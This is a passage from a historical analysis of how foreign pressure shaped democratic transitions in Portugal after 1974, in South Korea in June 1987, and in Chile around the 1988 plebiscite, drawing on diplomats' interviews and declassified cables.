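European governments and parties also tried to build up the Socialist Party as a civilian force that the officers would have to deal with. In April 1974 it was a tiny group of professors and lawyers. Germans and Swedes in particular then paid for its premises, its equipment and the salaries of hundreds of staff. They also modernised the Socialist newspaper *República* and sent experts in organisation, propaganda and election tactics. *The Federal Republic of Germany and the Portuguese Transition to Democracy* (Fonseca, 2009) describes how the West Germans divided the work. The government pressed the Portuguese authorities, while Willy Brandt's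 Social Democrats supported the Socialists and rallied other European leaders. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats, organised party structures and trade unions in Portugal.

Soares's foreign friends gave him prestige as well as money. Through his frequent meetings with Brandt, Olof Palme of Sweden and François Mitterrand of France, he appeared to voters as the Portuguese politician whom Europe took seriously. In the summer of 1975 the European Socialists set up a committee of solidarity with Portuguese democrats, which even discussed military intervention if the Communists took over permanently. European conservatives were slower to find a partner, but eventually supported the CDS, a small Christian democratic party that closely copied their programme and was under constant threat of a ban.

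Muñoz (2017) argues that West German support was essential to the Socialists' victory over the Communists. In a later article with Balios, he calls party cooperation important but not central, and considers the conditional aid much more effective. The timing supports his earlier view, because the party money was in use before the election, while the Community's loans were still under discussion the following spring.

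The election results also suggest that most Portuguese voters would probably have rejected the Communists even without help from Bonn or Stockholm. Pluralist parties won 72 percent of the vote. The Socialists took 38 points of this, and most of the other 34 went to the Popular Democrats, whom the European conservatives had courted unsuccessfully. Foreign money more plausibly gave the Socialists the organisation to come first, and to bring large crowds into the streets when they left the government in July. This mattered to the moderate officers, who would otherwise have faced Gonçalves without a strong civilian ally.

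### The end of the Council of the Revolution

The military stayed in politics after the radicals were defeated. Under the constitution of April 1976, the Council of the Revolution still included the president, the military chiefs and 14 other officers. It could rule laws unconstitutional, and it alone could legislate on the organisation and discipline of the armed forces. Portugal applied to join the Community on 28 March 1977, parliament abolished the Council in August 1982, and Portugal became a member in January 1986. The officers may have given way so that the country could join, but this sequence alone does not show that they did.

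However, the timetable for the officers' departure was older than Portugal's application to join the Community. On 26 February 1976 the officers and the parties signed a second pact, which replaced the one of April 1975. They agreed that the first parliament would sit for four years and that the next would have the power to amend the constitution. Carrilho observes in *Da consolidação tutelada ao predomínio civil democrático* that the Council was therefore expected to end with the revision due in 1982, although tension between officers and civilians grew as the date approached.

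The Council had lost much of its hold on the army by then, largely because of Eanes. He was elected president in June 1976 with the support of the Socialists and the two main parties to their right, and he also chaired the Council and served as chief of the general staff. Castaño, in *The military and democratic consolidation*, draws on the Council's minutes to show how he used these powers. In August 1976 he told members who commanded troops to choose between their commands and their seats. Two of the five men left the Council and three stayed, though Eanes let one of the three keep his command of the Lisbon region. Eanes also returned control of senior appointments to the regular hierarchy. The Council made only four of the 275 proposals for promotion to general and rejected only eight of the others.

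Some members of the Council complained in meetings that it was fading away and ought to defend the revolution more actively. The service chiefs, who also sat on it, wanted the military to stay out of party politics. Castaño concludes that the dispute was not between civilians and soldiers, since both sides included some of each. In his view, officers who wanted to keep politics out of the military did much to put it under civilian control.

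The parties still had to change the constitution, which required a two-thirds majority. The centre-right alliance in government held only 134 of the 250 seats, so it had to bargain with the Socialists. They agreed to abolish the Council, put the armed forces under the government and reduce the president's powers. In return for their votes, the Socialists demanded that the constitution's economic model be kept. Eanes disliked the loss of presidential power, but he refused to obstruct the revision when the Communists and several Council members urged him to dissolve parliament before it could finish. Parliament passed the revision on 12 August 1982 with 195 votes. Castaño (2025), in *A revisão constitucional de 1982, a extinção do Conselho da Revolução*, warns against treating the result as inevitable, because people in both military and civilian circles tried to stop it.

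Very little direct evidence links the abolition to accession to the Community. Accession does not appear as a reason in the Council minutes that Castaño cites or in the party agreements he describes.

The Community did not treat the Council as an obstacle either. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on Portugal's application in May 1978, and negotiations began on 17 October, according to CVCE. The following month, the European Parliament received Eanes on an official visit, although he chaired the Council. On 9 July 1982, five weeks before the vote to abolish the Council, a Parliament resolution in CVCE's collection called for faster negotiations with Spain and Portugal. Community aid programmes for Portugal between 1975 and 1984 totalled 875 million units, mostly in loans, and programmes that began while the Council still existed accounted for 600 million of this.

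The Community could have objected under its declaration of April 1978, since the unelected officers of the Council of the Revolution could strike down the laws of an elected parliament. Member governments may have decided that the Council would not last and that a public demand would only provoke its defenders. They may also have thought that Eanes, who had defeated the radicals in 1975, was the best available guarantee of democracy.

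The prospect of accession could have influenced Portuguese politicians even without a formal condition. According to Santana Pereira and Sanches, in *Portugal*, the government elected in 1976 saw membership as a way to consolidate democracy and as a condition for economic development. Soares toured the Community's capitals in early 1977 with democracy as his main argument. In January 1982 the prime minister, Francisco Pinto Balsemão, discussed the negotiations in Brussels, and in February a leader of the Portuguese industrial association asked the Community to avoid unnecessary delays. If Eanes had dissolved parliament that summer to save a military council, he would have damaged Portugal's case for entry. He may well have considered this. To show that it affected his decision, historians would need a record of him or his advisers discussing it, or a message in which a Community official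 told the Portuguese to abolish the military council.

Portugal did not sign its accession treaty until 12 June 1985, almost three years after parliament had voted to abolish the Council of the Revolution. The member governments had chosen to negotiate with Portugal and Spain at the same time, so Portugal had to wait while they argued over Spanish farming and their own budget. *The Third Enlargement*, a report on the archives of the Council of Ministers, says that an end to the talks became foreseeable only when Mitterrand changed his economic policy in 1982 and 1983.

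## South Korea: American pressure in June 1987

The United States had more leverage over Chun Doo-hwan than the Community ever had over Franco or the Greek Colonels, and Chun had no other patron. But for most of his presidency, American officials made little visible use of this leverage.

### Holding Chun to his promise

The Reagan administration stopped publicly criticising South Korean repression when it took office in 1981, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified papers. Reagan later praised Chun for promising to hand over power in 1988. The Los Angeles Times article *Reagan Accents the Positive, Praises S. Korea for Political Relaxation* likened this to positive reinforcement.

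On 6 February 1987, Gaston Sigur, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told an audience in New York that Chun would be the first major Korean president to retire peacefully and that history would praise him. Bradley Martin, who covered the events of 1987 as a reporter, reads the speech as a polite warning that Chun had to leave and that his successor needed a democratic mandate (Asia Times, 2020).

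In April Chun broke off talks with the opposition about a new constitution and announced that the next president would be elected indirectly, as he had been. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plan to Coax S. Korea to Democracy Shattered* (1987) reported that this left the Reagan administration without a fallback. American officials still said that a peaceful transfer of power by any means would be an important step forward. Chun could reasonably have concluded that they would tolerate a managed succession.

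Some American officials had wanted a firmer line. In November 1986 the CIA's head of East Asian analysis wrote to the agency's director that the worst outcome for the United States would be to "stand idly by" while Chun forced through a constitution that kept him in control. The Asan Forum's *The Case of South Korea*, which quotes this memo and other declassified assessments, shows that the agency had doubted Chun's intentions for at least a year.

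Early in 1987 a student, Park Jong-cheol, died under police torture. The police first claimed he had died when an officer hit a desk. *The 1987 June Democratic Struggle* recounts that the autopsy exposed the lie and outraged people well beyond the universities. On 10 June Chun's party nominated Roh Tae-woo for president with 7,260 of 7,309 votes, and protests began across the country.

### 17 to 19 June

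The fullest account of the next three days comes from Thomas Dunlop, the American embassy's political counsellor, in a 1996 interview published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories. On the night of 17 June, he recalled, Washington told him that the White House had cleared a letter from Reagan to Chun. The ambassador, James Lilley, was away from Seoul, so Dunlop requested an appointment for him to see Chun on the afternoon of the 18th. The next morning a foreign ministry official told Dunlop that Chun would not receive Lilley, and that the embassy could post the letter or slip it under the door. Dunlop lost his temper and shouted down the telephone, demanding to know who had decided this. The foreign minister later rang to offer 19 June instead.

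Schelling describes being impossible to reach as one of the defences against a threat, and Chun would have needed to keep it up for only another day. But he may already have known what Reagan wanted. *In Pursuit of Democratization and Engagement* (Lee 2020) reports that Yu Myung-hwan, a foreign ministry official, obtained a copy of the letter from the embassy on the evening of the 18th and sent a summary to the Blue House, the president's office, before Lilley's meeting.

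Rioting grew worse that night. In the port of Pusan, the police chief told the American consul that his men were too tired to go on and that he had asked Seoul for soldiers. Around noon on 19 June, the radio announced that the prime minister would address the nation at midnight. The embassy took this to mean martial law, although neither its military staff nor the CIA had warned of it. Dunlop said the embassy later learned that Chun had decided on martial law late on Thursday night or early on Friday and had told the prime minister to prepare a declaration. He did not name the embassy's source, so the order is likely but not certain.

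Lilley saw Chun alone at two o'clock and was back at the embassy by 4.40. Chun usually dominated such conversations, but this time he mostly listened. Lilley told him that martial law would be a disaster for South Korea and for its relationship with the United States. An hour or two after Lilley's return, the radio announced that the prime minister would not speak after all.

The response followed American pressure much more closely here than anywhere in southern Europe. Dunlop nevertheless denied that the American message had suddenly turned events around. Many people, including some of Chun's top military leaders, were giving Chun the same advice, and Dunlop's best estimate was that he could not withstand the combined pressure. *The Case of South Korea* goes slightly further, suggesting that American pressure may have tipped the balance, because everything happened within a few hours.

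If Chun had read by noon the summary that Yu sent to the Blue House, he let the radio announce the speech even though he knew what Reagan wanted. In that case the letter alone had not been enough, and he changed his mind that afternoon because of Lilley's spoken message, the Korean commanders or both.

### What Reagan wrote and what Lilley said

As Dunlop remembered it, Reagan told Chun in a strongly worded letter that this was one of a few "defining moments" and that the alliance would be "under severe strain" if the political process broke down and Chun cancelled the presidential election.

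The passage that Martin quotes is much milder. In it, Reagan wrote that the American commitment to South Korea had to include sound democratic institutions, "in the interest of long-term stability". Martin interprets this as a threat that Chun might have to answer to his own people and army for breaking the alliance and might also lose the 1988 Olympics, but the quoted words mention neither penalty.

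The two versions are easier to reconcile if the warning about the alliance was largely spoken. Dunlop had told the foreign ministry that Lilley was under instructions to add "a few additional words", and nine years later he may have confused the letter with the conversation. Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* also describes a gently worded letter and a blunter ambassador. Lilley wrote in his memoir, *China Hands*, that before the meeting he had secured the agreement of General William Livsey, the American commander in Korea. Chun would have taken the warning more seriously if he believed that the American military shared it.

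The letter may also have been mild because work on it had begun before the emergency. The withdrawal sheet in the Reagan Library's *Korea (06/01/1987 - 06/14/1987)*, a folder from the files of the White House aide James Kelly, lists memos dated 3 and 11 June about a letter to Chun. It also lists a six-page letter from Chun to Reagan dated 22 April. Reagan's staff were therefore working on a letter, perhaps just a reply to Chun's, a week before the protests began.

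Neither Reagan nor Lilley threatened to withdraw troops in any of these accounts. Lynn Turk, another American diplomat in Seoul at the time, told Martin that it was hard to say how the United States would have reacted to a crackdown, though it might have demanded that Chun and Roh step down. The threat was poorly specified by Schelling's standards, but the demand was clear, and anyone with a radio would know at midnight whether Chun had complied. David Straub, who also served in Seoul, told Martin that conservative South Koreans felt strategically dependent on the United States. People who felt that way could imagine the penalty without being told what it was.

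Chun's own account is of limited help in explaining why he changed his mind. Dunlop had said that nobody would know the reason unless Chun wrote his memoirs "and we can believe them". Chun published them in 2017, and Lee calls them controversial. By then a court had convicted him over the 1979 coup and the 1980 killings in Gwangju, so he had a strong reason to present himself as the man who gave the country democracy.

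The American record is also incomplete. The withdrawal sheet in the Reagan Library's *Korea (07/28/1987 - 07/29/1987)* shows that archivists were still withholding Reagan's letter, a two-page document dated 18 June, in 2010. A museum in Seoul and the Wilson Center in Washington printed the text in 2017. The same sheet lists a four-page letter that Chun wrote to Reagan on 2 July, three days after Roh's declaration, which might contain Chun's first explanation of what he had done. The official documentary volume on Japan and Korea for 1985 to 1988 remains unpublished, and the U.S. State Department's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)* listed it as "Being Cleared" in May 2026. Even a complete American record would mainly document what Americans said and heard. The most important missing evidence is Korean, such as the orders sent to army units on 18 and 19 June and notes of what the commanders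 told Chun.

### Other reasons to keep the army out

Dunlop had watched students riot every spring around the anniversary of Gwangju, and shopkeepers usually lost patience with them within days. In June 1987 the demonstrations lasted longer, spread to several cities and drew public support. Martin lists office workers, organised labour and the Catholic Church among those who joined. Stephen Solarz, the congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on Asia, gave credit first to the South Korean people. He thought that economic growth and education had produced a large middle class eager for political freedom.

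The crowds were so large that the government struggled to control them. Turk, who reported from the streets, explained that the regime had built up a huge riot police force, which included conscripts, so that it would not need the army. Demonstrators overwhelmed this force in Seoul. They also overwhelmed the reinforcements, whose deployment left other cities exposed. In Turk's account, Chun then had to choose between army units full of conscripts, which he considered too risky to use, and the special forces who had done the killing in Gwangju and did not want to do crowd control again.

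If Turk was right, repression might have failed even with American approval. His account is hard to reconcile with Chun's apparent order, though, since Chun had little reason to prepare martial law if he knew the army would refuse. Perhaps Chun was less sure of the army's reluctance than Turk was, and learned of it only when his commanders advised him against the order.

In February 1985, CIA analysts judged the chances "better than even" that senior officers would replace Chun with one of their own if he called on the army to restore order. Reagan's letter came more than two years later, so it cannot have created the officers' doubts. It could have strengthened them, because these were pivotal officers in an army that would have fought any war alongside the Americans. But neither Dunlop nor Turk named a commander who cited the alliance as his reason for opposing martial law.

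The Olympics were due to open in Seoul in September 1988, and the government had staked much of its prestige on them. Roh told the party convention on 10 June, a week before Reagan's letter arrived, that he could not overemphasise their importance. Turk thought that the Games "played a huge role". He remembered Americans hinting that Los Angeles, which had hosted in 1984, could do so again.

The International Olympic Committee controlled the Games, but the danger of losing them was believable without an American threat, because teams and tourists could have stayed away from a city under martial law. This gave the government a reason to avoid disorder of any kind, not specifically to end dictatorship. The Games favoured compromise only because a quick crackdown looked unlikely. With more than a year to go, a ruler confident of a quick and complete crackdown might have seen the Games as a reason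 to carry it out early.

### The concession of 29 June

After the prime minister's speech was cancelled, the plan for an indirect presidential election was still in place, and Roh was still the obvious winner. Ten days later he went on television and agreed to what the opposition had demanded. He proposed a direct presidential election and a transfer of power in February 1988, the release of most political prisoners, a freer press and the restoration of political rights to Kim Dae-jung, the best-known dissident. The New Republic's *Seoul Searching* reported that people had expected only the concessions needed to stop the rioting. Chun endorsed the proposals in full two days later.

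According to Dunlop, Reagan urged Chun in a letter to step down as promised, and not to declare martial law or cancel the 1987 election. At the time, that election was to be indirect, so Chun could have done everything Reagan asked and still installed Roh through the electoral college.

Sigur flew to Seoul after the crisis of 19 June. He saw the foreign minister on the 23rd and Chun on the 24th, held a press conference on the 25th and was due to report to Reagan the next day. On 26 June Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser and a former ambassador in Lisbon, set out American policy in a private letter to Joseph Bosco, a Washington lawyer. Bosco had urged him to take a stronger stand and reminded him of his success in Portugal. Carlucci replied that the administration was committed to democratic methods and wanted restraint from both sides, but also held "a belief that we cannot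 tell the Koreans what specific arrangements are right". The letter is in the Reagan Library's *Korea (06/20/1987 - 07/01/1987)*. It is strong evidence that the United States had not demanded direct elections, since Carlucci was answering a complaint that the administration was doing too little and would have had good reason to mention such a demand.

American pressure probably still contributed to the concession indirectly. Without troops, the government needed a settlement that the crowds would accept, and the crowds wanted to elect the president directly, as South Koreans had until the early 1970s. Straub believed the American position also encouraged the opposition, because both sides knew there were limits to how far the government could go.

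Chun and Roh later disagreed about which of them had made the decision. In his memoirs, Chun claimed that he had forced a reluctant Roh to issue the declaration. Roh told Lee in August 1987 that he had made the decision himself. In the declaration, Roh said that he would take the plan to President Chun and would resign as candidate and party chairman if Chun rejected it. If Chun's version is true, the threat to resign was staged to make Roh popular. Roh also said that he still preferred a parliamentary system but that the public did not want one.

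The concession was less of a sacrifice than it looked. Turk said that Chun and Roh were fairly certain that the two main opposition leaders, Kim Dae-jung and Kim Young-sam, would fail to agree on a single candidate, which gave Roh a good chance of winning. Restoring Kim Dae-jung's rights removed the main legal obstacle to his running against Kim Young-sam. In December Roh won with about 37% of the vote, while the two Kims shared 55%. In terms of the earlier numerical example, a negotiated exit had a high value because the regime might keep the presidency. Turk offered to tell Martin in a bar what might have happened if Chun and Roh had expected to lose.

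The army could still have intervened before the vote. Solarz warned on 20 July that disgruntled officers might act on their own. When Sigur returned in September, an American cable about his call on the deputy foreign minister was titled "Don't Worry; The Military Will Not Intervene".

### Why May 1980 ended differently

In 1980 Chun used the army against large protests. He had the same American ally then, and many of the same officers around him. American leverage already existed, so it cannot by itself explain why events took another course in 1987.

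American officials had used their influence differently in 1980, however. After Chun's coup of December 1979, they learned that other officers were plotting to remove him. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reports from declassified files that the American officials opposed a second coup because they thought it would end in disaster. The United States discouraged the only people who could have stopped Chun by force. Just after President Park's assassination, the Pentagon had advised that Washington should "avoid even the appearance of manipulating a puppet", according to *How Do You Solve a Problem like (South) Korea?*, a collection of Carter-era documents edited by Wampler (2017).

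In May 1980 students demanded an end to martial law. CIA analysts predicted on 14 May that the army would be reluctant to damage its image by using troops against them, and thought that worries about the American alliance might restrain Chun. Within days soldiers were killing people in Gwangju, a provincial capital in the south-west. According to Lim's *After the 12·12 Coup, Jeon Du-hwan 'Requested US Assistance'*, citizens there asked the United States to mediate and it refused. American officials feared that North Korea would exploit the turmoil, so they sent air and naval units to deter it, which also protected Chun from one of the risks of his crackdown.

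The protests of 1980 were easier to crush than those of 1987 because Chun could concentrate his forces in Gwangju once the uprising was largely confined there, whereas in 1987 the police were short of men in several cities. The sociologist Gi-Wook Shin argues in Stanford FSI's *Gi-Wook Shin on Gwangju and South Korea’s Democracy* that activists learned from their defeat to build an alliance between students and ordinary citizens. The Gwangju massacre damaged Chun's legitimacy for the rest of his presidency and, if Turk is right, made the army unwilling to repeat it.

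Chun's position had also changed. In 1980 he was still taking power and stood to lose all of it by retreating. The CIA had warned on 9 May that he might discount American opinion if he thought that the United States was out to get him and that his hold on the army was slipping. By 1987 he had promised to leave, and his old friend Roh was ready to succeed him. He could expect Roh to protect him, although Roh did not do so for long.

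Gwangju also gave American officials a reason to speak sooner. Chun's government had claimed American support for the crackdown, and Wampler notes that many South Koreans still consider the United States complicit. In 1985 students occupied an American library in Seoul. Another massacre by an American ally would have damaged American standing in South Korea far more than an awkward meeting with Chun.

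Chun gave way to American pressure once in the earlier crisis. His courts had sentenced Kim Dae-jung to death for supposedly instigating the Gwangju uprising, and the Carter administration spent its last months trying to save him. Reagan's officials secured a commutation, which Shorrock describes in *5.18* as an exchange for inviting Chun to the White House. The Americans had failed to persuade Chun to restore civilian rule, but he was willing to spare one prisoner for a reward he valued. Their request in June 1987 was similarly limited, because Chun could keep his troops in barracks without immediately leaving office or abandoning his plan for Roh to succeed him.

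## Chile: American pressure before and during the 1988 plebiscite

Pinochet's own constitution of 1980 required the plebiscite that ended his presidency, and it required a competitive election if Chileans rejected the military commanders' candidate. Outside pressure did not create the vote, although the opening titles of the Chilean film *No* claim that Pinochet called it under international pressure. Kornbluh (2013) corrects the film in *Oscars*, a collection of declassified American documents about the plebiscite.

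The United States could still influence how fair the vote was and whether Pinochet would accept a defeat. He had given reason to doubt that he would. In 1986 he told supporters in a small town, "We are not going to hand over the government for the heck of it," the Los Angeles Times' *Cracks Appear in Chile's Ruling Junta* reported.

### From embrace to pressure

The Reagan administration began on friendly terms with Pinochet. Carothers (1991), in *Democracy by Pressure*, writes that it replaced Jimmy Carter's human rights policy with "quiet diplomacy" and felt particular sympathy for a general who had overthrown a leftist president. The Reagan Library's *Topic Guide* (2025) lists two folders on a tea with Pinochet's wife in November 1982. James Theberge, the American ambassador at the time, kept his distance from Gabriel Valdés, the leader of the opposition Christian Democrats. Charlotte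 Roe, a political officer who arrived in 1985, recalled in an ADST interview that the United States had often criticised the centre-left parties for letting communists join their protests.

The size of those protests changed minds in the State Department in 1983 and 1984. *The Untold Story of How the Reagan Administration Got Rid of Pinochet*, by the historians Morris Morley and Chris McGillion in History News Network, describes officials as motivated more by American interests than by a new belief in democracy. Officials decided that a return to civilian rule would serve the United States better in the long run. Chile was also becoming an embarrassment as other Latin American dictatorships gave way to elected governments.

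Harry Barnes replaced Theberge in November 1985. *The American Ambassador Who Helped Stop a Coup in Chile* (Kornbluh, 2023) reports that Barnes had instructions to promote "the orderly restoration of democracy as speedily as possible" and to limit the influence of the Communist Party. Within weeks he visited Valdés at his office. In July 1986 he attended the funeral of Rodrigo Rojas, a teenage US resident whom soldiers had burned to death. Pinochet eventually barred him from the presidential palace, so Barnes could not count on a private meeting in a crisis like the one the ambassador in Seoul had with the ruler there. But he had good contacts among the officers and politicians around Pinochet.

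Pinochet could have found the new policy hard to interpret. Morley and McGillion (2015), in *Abandoning Pinochet*, cite American newspaper reports from January 1987 that the United States had softened its position towards him, and a report from February that it had vetoed a World Bank role in a loan to Chile. They explain that the scandal over illegal arms transfers to Nicaraguan rebels damaged the National Security Council and the CIA that year, and returned control of foreign policy to the State Department under George Shultz.

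Shultz also had a grievance over the 1976 car bombing in Washington that killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister, and an American colleague, Ronni Moffitt. *Secret CIA Report* (2015) describes a memorandum to Shultz about a CIA assessment that Pinochet had ordered Letelier's murder. Roe considered the Letelier case a major factor in Pinochet's downfall.

The case also gave the army a reason to stay in power. In May 1988 the CIA's station in Santiago reported "great fear" among officers that a civilian government would help the United States pursue the case, along with other abuses. In the numerical example used earlier, the prospect of a trial lowers the value of a negotiated exit. American prosecutors were making such an exit less attractive to Chilean officers while American diplomats urged the same officers to respect the vote.

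### What the pressure cost the regime

The economic measures were mild. In November 1986 the United States abstained on a $250 million World Bank loan to Chile rather than voting no, and the bank approved it. The National Security Council had met to discuss Chile that month, so the abstention was deliberate. In December 1987 Reagan suspended Chile's tariff preferences. Chilean exporters could still sell to the United States, but some of them now had to pay duty.

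The abstention cost Chile nothing directly, unless it made commercial banks more cautious. Losing the preferences hurt particular exporters but hardly threatened the regime. Roe remembered that boycotts hurt Chile economically and that reformers inside the government knew it. Morley and McGillion, however, call the economic pressure "largely symbolic", and the campaign supports their view. Pinochet campaigned on his economic record, which the American embassy described in September 1988 as his strong suit. If sanctions had seriously damaged the economy, he could not have made that argument.

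Public criticism cost the regime no money and gave Pinochet a chance to denounce "Yanqui imperialism". It may have had more effect on his colleagues. Morley and McGillion write that the State Department persuaded Reagan to publicly reject Pinochet's claim that Chile had to choose between military rule and chaos. They think this strengthened members of the junta who had tired of Pinochet's ambitions.

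Richard Schifter, the assistant secretary of state for human rights, could also offer American recognition of the result. In *Richard Schifter on the role of the State Department*, he recalled meeting the Chilean ambassador about every two weeks in 1988 to spell out standards for a valid vote. Registration offices had to open in the evenings or at weekends, when people were not at work. The government had to give the opposition access to the press, and later to radio and television. These demands were specific and easy to check, as Schelling recommends, and the government largely met them. Schifter explained that it did so because Pinochet expected to win anyway.

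If he was right, the inducement worked because Pinochet misjudged the consequences of complying. Pinochet conceded evening office hours and some airtime because he expected a victory that foreigners would have to recognise. He also faced pressure within Chile. The Constitutional Tribunal objected to parts of the electoral law in April 1988, and Roe credited a Chilean court with securing equal television time. From early September each side had 15 minutes a night, and the No campaign's programmes became the most watched on Chilean television.

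American money went to the opposition's electoral work. Kornbluh reports that the National Democratic Institute, an American foundation linked to the Democratic Party, provided about $1.6 million for voter registration, education, polling, media consultants and a parallel count of the votes. Roe put American assistance at $1.5 million. The two figures probably cover much of the same money, so they should not be added together. Kornbluh cites no document for his figure, and Roe was speaking from memory about 17 years later, but the figures are close enough to establish the scale. Either amount comes to a little over 20 cents for each of the 7.4 million Chileans who registered, while anyone who needed an identity card to register had to pay nearly $5 for it.

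Much of the American help was expertise. Chile had held no free national election since 1973, and few of the opposition's younger workers had ever organised one. Genaro Arriagada, who ran the No campaign, asked Frank Greer, a Washington political consultant, for help. Greer visited at least six times in 1987 and 1988 and helped design a plan to register voters precinct by precinct. One of his associates wrote a 194-page manual and trained the volunteers.

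The No side won by more than 800,000 votes, and nobody can say how many of those votes the manual produced. Chileans did the registering at some risk to themselves, and 92% of those eligible had signed up by the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amid Tension and Rumors of Violence, Chileans Vote Today on Pinochet*. Roe, who had good reason to be proud of the American contribution, said it was "not the main story". The parallel count may have mattered more than anything else the money paid for, because of who came to rely on it.

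### The warnings

A week before the vote, Barnes sent a secret cable predicting a modest victory for the No (U.S. Embassy in Santiago, *The Chilean Plebiscite*, 29 September 1988). He expected the armed forces to respect the result because, he wrote, they wanted legitimacy for the system they had built and believed it would protect their interests whoever won. He had no firm intelligence that anyone was planning an *auto-golpe*, a coup by the president against his own constitution, and thought one unlikely, but he could not rule it out.

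That changed the next day, when Mónica Jiménez, who ran a non-partisan voter education campaign, telephoned Roe with a warning from her brother Jorge, the opposition's contact with the military. Jorge said Pinochet planned to provoke violence on the night of the vote, blame the left, bring out the soldiers and stop the count. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that a serving officer, Brigadier General Jorge Zincke, had passed word of the plot indirectly to Jiménez's organisation. American intelligence agencies heard similar reports from their own sources in the army.

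On 1 October Barnes summarised the plan for Washington. If Pinochet was winning, he would do nothing. If the vote was close, he would rely on fraud and coercion, and if the No was clearly ahead, he would "use violence and terror to stop the process". The secret police, the CNI, would carry out the violence, and Barnes expected many deaths.

The State Department called in the Chilean ambassador on Sunday 2 October. The U.S. State Department's *Plan to Disrupt Chile's Plebiscite* (1988), a note for Reagan's evening reading the next day, lists the other channels. Barnes had delivered warnings in Santiago, and the CIA's station chief had instructions to warn the secret police. American officers in Washington and at Southern Command, the US military headquarters for Latin America, had spoken to their Chilean contacts. The British had done the same at American request. Margaret Thatcher's government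 was on good terms with Pinochet, so he could not easily dismiss a British message as the work of his enemies.

According to the diplomats' talking points, the plan would "seriously damage relations with the United States and utterly destroy Chile's reputation". The talking points mentioned no specific loan or trade measure. Roe recalled a threat that Reagan would denounce to the whole world any disruption. The threat was easy to believe, with several hundred observers and more than 1,600 foreign journalists in Chile for the vote.

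On Monday 3 October the State Department's spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, said publicly that the department knew of reports that the Chilean government planned to cancel the plebiscite or nullify the result, "and we take them seriously". Chile's interior minister, Sergio Fernández, called the reports a coarse opposition ploy. But by Tuesday his ministry and the Chilean embassy had assured the United States that the government would hold the vote on schedule and respect the result.

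The foreign minister, Hernán Errázuriz's predecessor Ricardo García, wanted to know more.

The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Minister Garcia-Ambassador Barnes Discussion* (1988) records that Garcia pressed Barnes for details late on 4 October. Barnes told him that the information came from senior army generals, that the plotters would decide early the next afternoon, and that he was not bluffing. He added that the armed forces could handle any communist violence without closing the polls. The government now knew that the United States had learned of the plot and would not accept such violence as an excuse.

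### The night of 5 October

Turnout was about 98% of registered voters. Barnes recalled that around seven in the evening, state television reported a lead for the Yes and then switched to old situation comedies. The government stopped its hourly reports. The opposition's early returns showed the No ahead by 62% to 37%.

In November an informant told the CIA that the delay was deliberate. The interior ministry would announce a false lead for Pinochet, call his supporters out to celebrate, and wait for the opposition to react. Street fighting would then justify bringing in the army and suspending the plebiscite. The Carabineros, the national police, prevented this by refusing an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations in the capital. No crowds gathered to fight, so Pinochet lost his pretext before he asked anyone for emergency powers.

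The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* (1988) gives the best account of what followed. Early in the evening the government cut off the junta's navy, air force and police commanders from the official results, so they had to rely on the No campaign's count, which American money had helped to organise. Around midnight Admiral José Merino of the navy was about to go to bed, but the other commanders insisted on seeing Pinochet.

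General Fernando Matthei of the air force told reporters outside the palace that the No seemed to have won. According to the report, he did so to limit Pinochet's options. The meeting began at 1.05 a.m. Pinochet was furious and had a document ready for the others to sign that would give him extraordinary powers. He spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Fernández argued that 43% was really a win. Matthei refused to sign. When Pinochet asked again, Matthei replied that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. General Rodolfo Stange of the police and General Humberto Gordon, who represented the army on the junta, also refused. The tension was so great that another general in the room collapsed with the first stage of a heart attack.

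The final result was 54.7% for the No and 43% for the Yes. Accounts that give 56% to 44% leave out blank and spoiled ballots.

### Had the commanders already decided?

Roe believed the American threat had worked. Her evidence was that members of the junta later confirmed the plan was real, but that does not show that a warning stopped it. If the accounts of that night are right, the warnings did not deter Pinochet himself, who held back the results and asked for emergency powers after the United States had used every channel it had to tell him not to.

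The warnings could still have influenced the pivotal officers, but there are signs that they had made up their minds earlier. The services other than the army were uneasy about Pinochet by 1986. *Plebiscito en Chile* (Mellado Prado, 1989) notes that Pinochet imposed his candidacy despite the doubts of the navy and the air force. Matthei and Stange had already discussed what to do if he tried to overturn a No victory. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chile* (1988), based on information up to the night of 3 October, forecast that the other commanders would resist such an attempt because of their commitment to the constitution. It also reported that most army officers favoured accepting a No, barring massive violence. It did not mention American warnings as a reason for either expectation.

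On the other hand, the same commanders had given way to Pinochet only five weeks before, when they nominated him unanimously on 30 August. Country Studies suggests that any doubters went along partly because they believed in military unity. A commander who had put unity first in August might have done so again in October, especially if there had been widespread fighting in the streets.

The American warnings made this less likely in one way. Oakley's statement was public, so each officer knew that the others had heard of the plan and that the world would suspect the government of causing any violence. Knowing this would have made it easier to refuse. But the opposition was also voicing its fears in the press, and Matthei's remark to the reporters was a far stronger signal than anything from Washington.

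No document or participant quoted in these accounts gives the American warning as a commander's reason for refusing Pinochet. Matthei's recorded argument was that Pinochet had lost. Barnes, who had led the American effort to warn the Chileans, said years later that nobody could have predicted the refusal, and did not claim credit for it. On this evidence, the commanders would probably have refused even without the warnings, though perhaps with more hesitation.

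Kornbluh's account differs less from Morley and McGillion's than their titles suggest. In 2023 Kornbluh called exposing the plot Barnes's most significant achievement, and he writes that American officials lobbied the commanders to oppose the plot. But the National Security Archive's 2018 account, which presents the documents he curated, attributes the plot's failure to regime insiders who revealed it and then would not carry it out. Morley and McGillion judge that the White House played "a less than decisive role" in ending military rule. Their judgment covers the whole period from 1983, while Kornbluh's strongest claims concern five days. The documents show energetic American diplomacy during those five days, but they do not contradict Morley and McGillion's judgment.

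### What the secret reports can prove

The cables are good evidence of what American officials knew and did. They show that the officials took the plot seriously by 1 October and sent warnings before the vote, but they are weaker evidence of what Chileans intended or why they acted.

The report on the junta meeting is marked "not finally evaluated intelligence". Its information is dated 27 October, three weeks after the meeting, when the press had already published several versions of what happened. Censors removed the name of the source. The text describes Matthei telling someone that his mission was "to defuse the bomb", so the source was probably close to Matthei, whom the report portrays very favourably.

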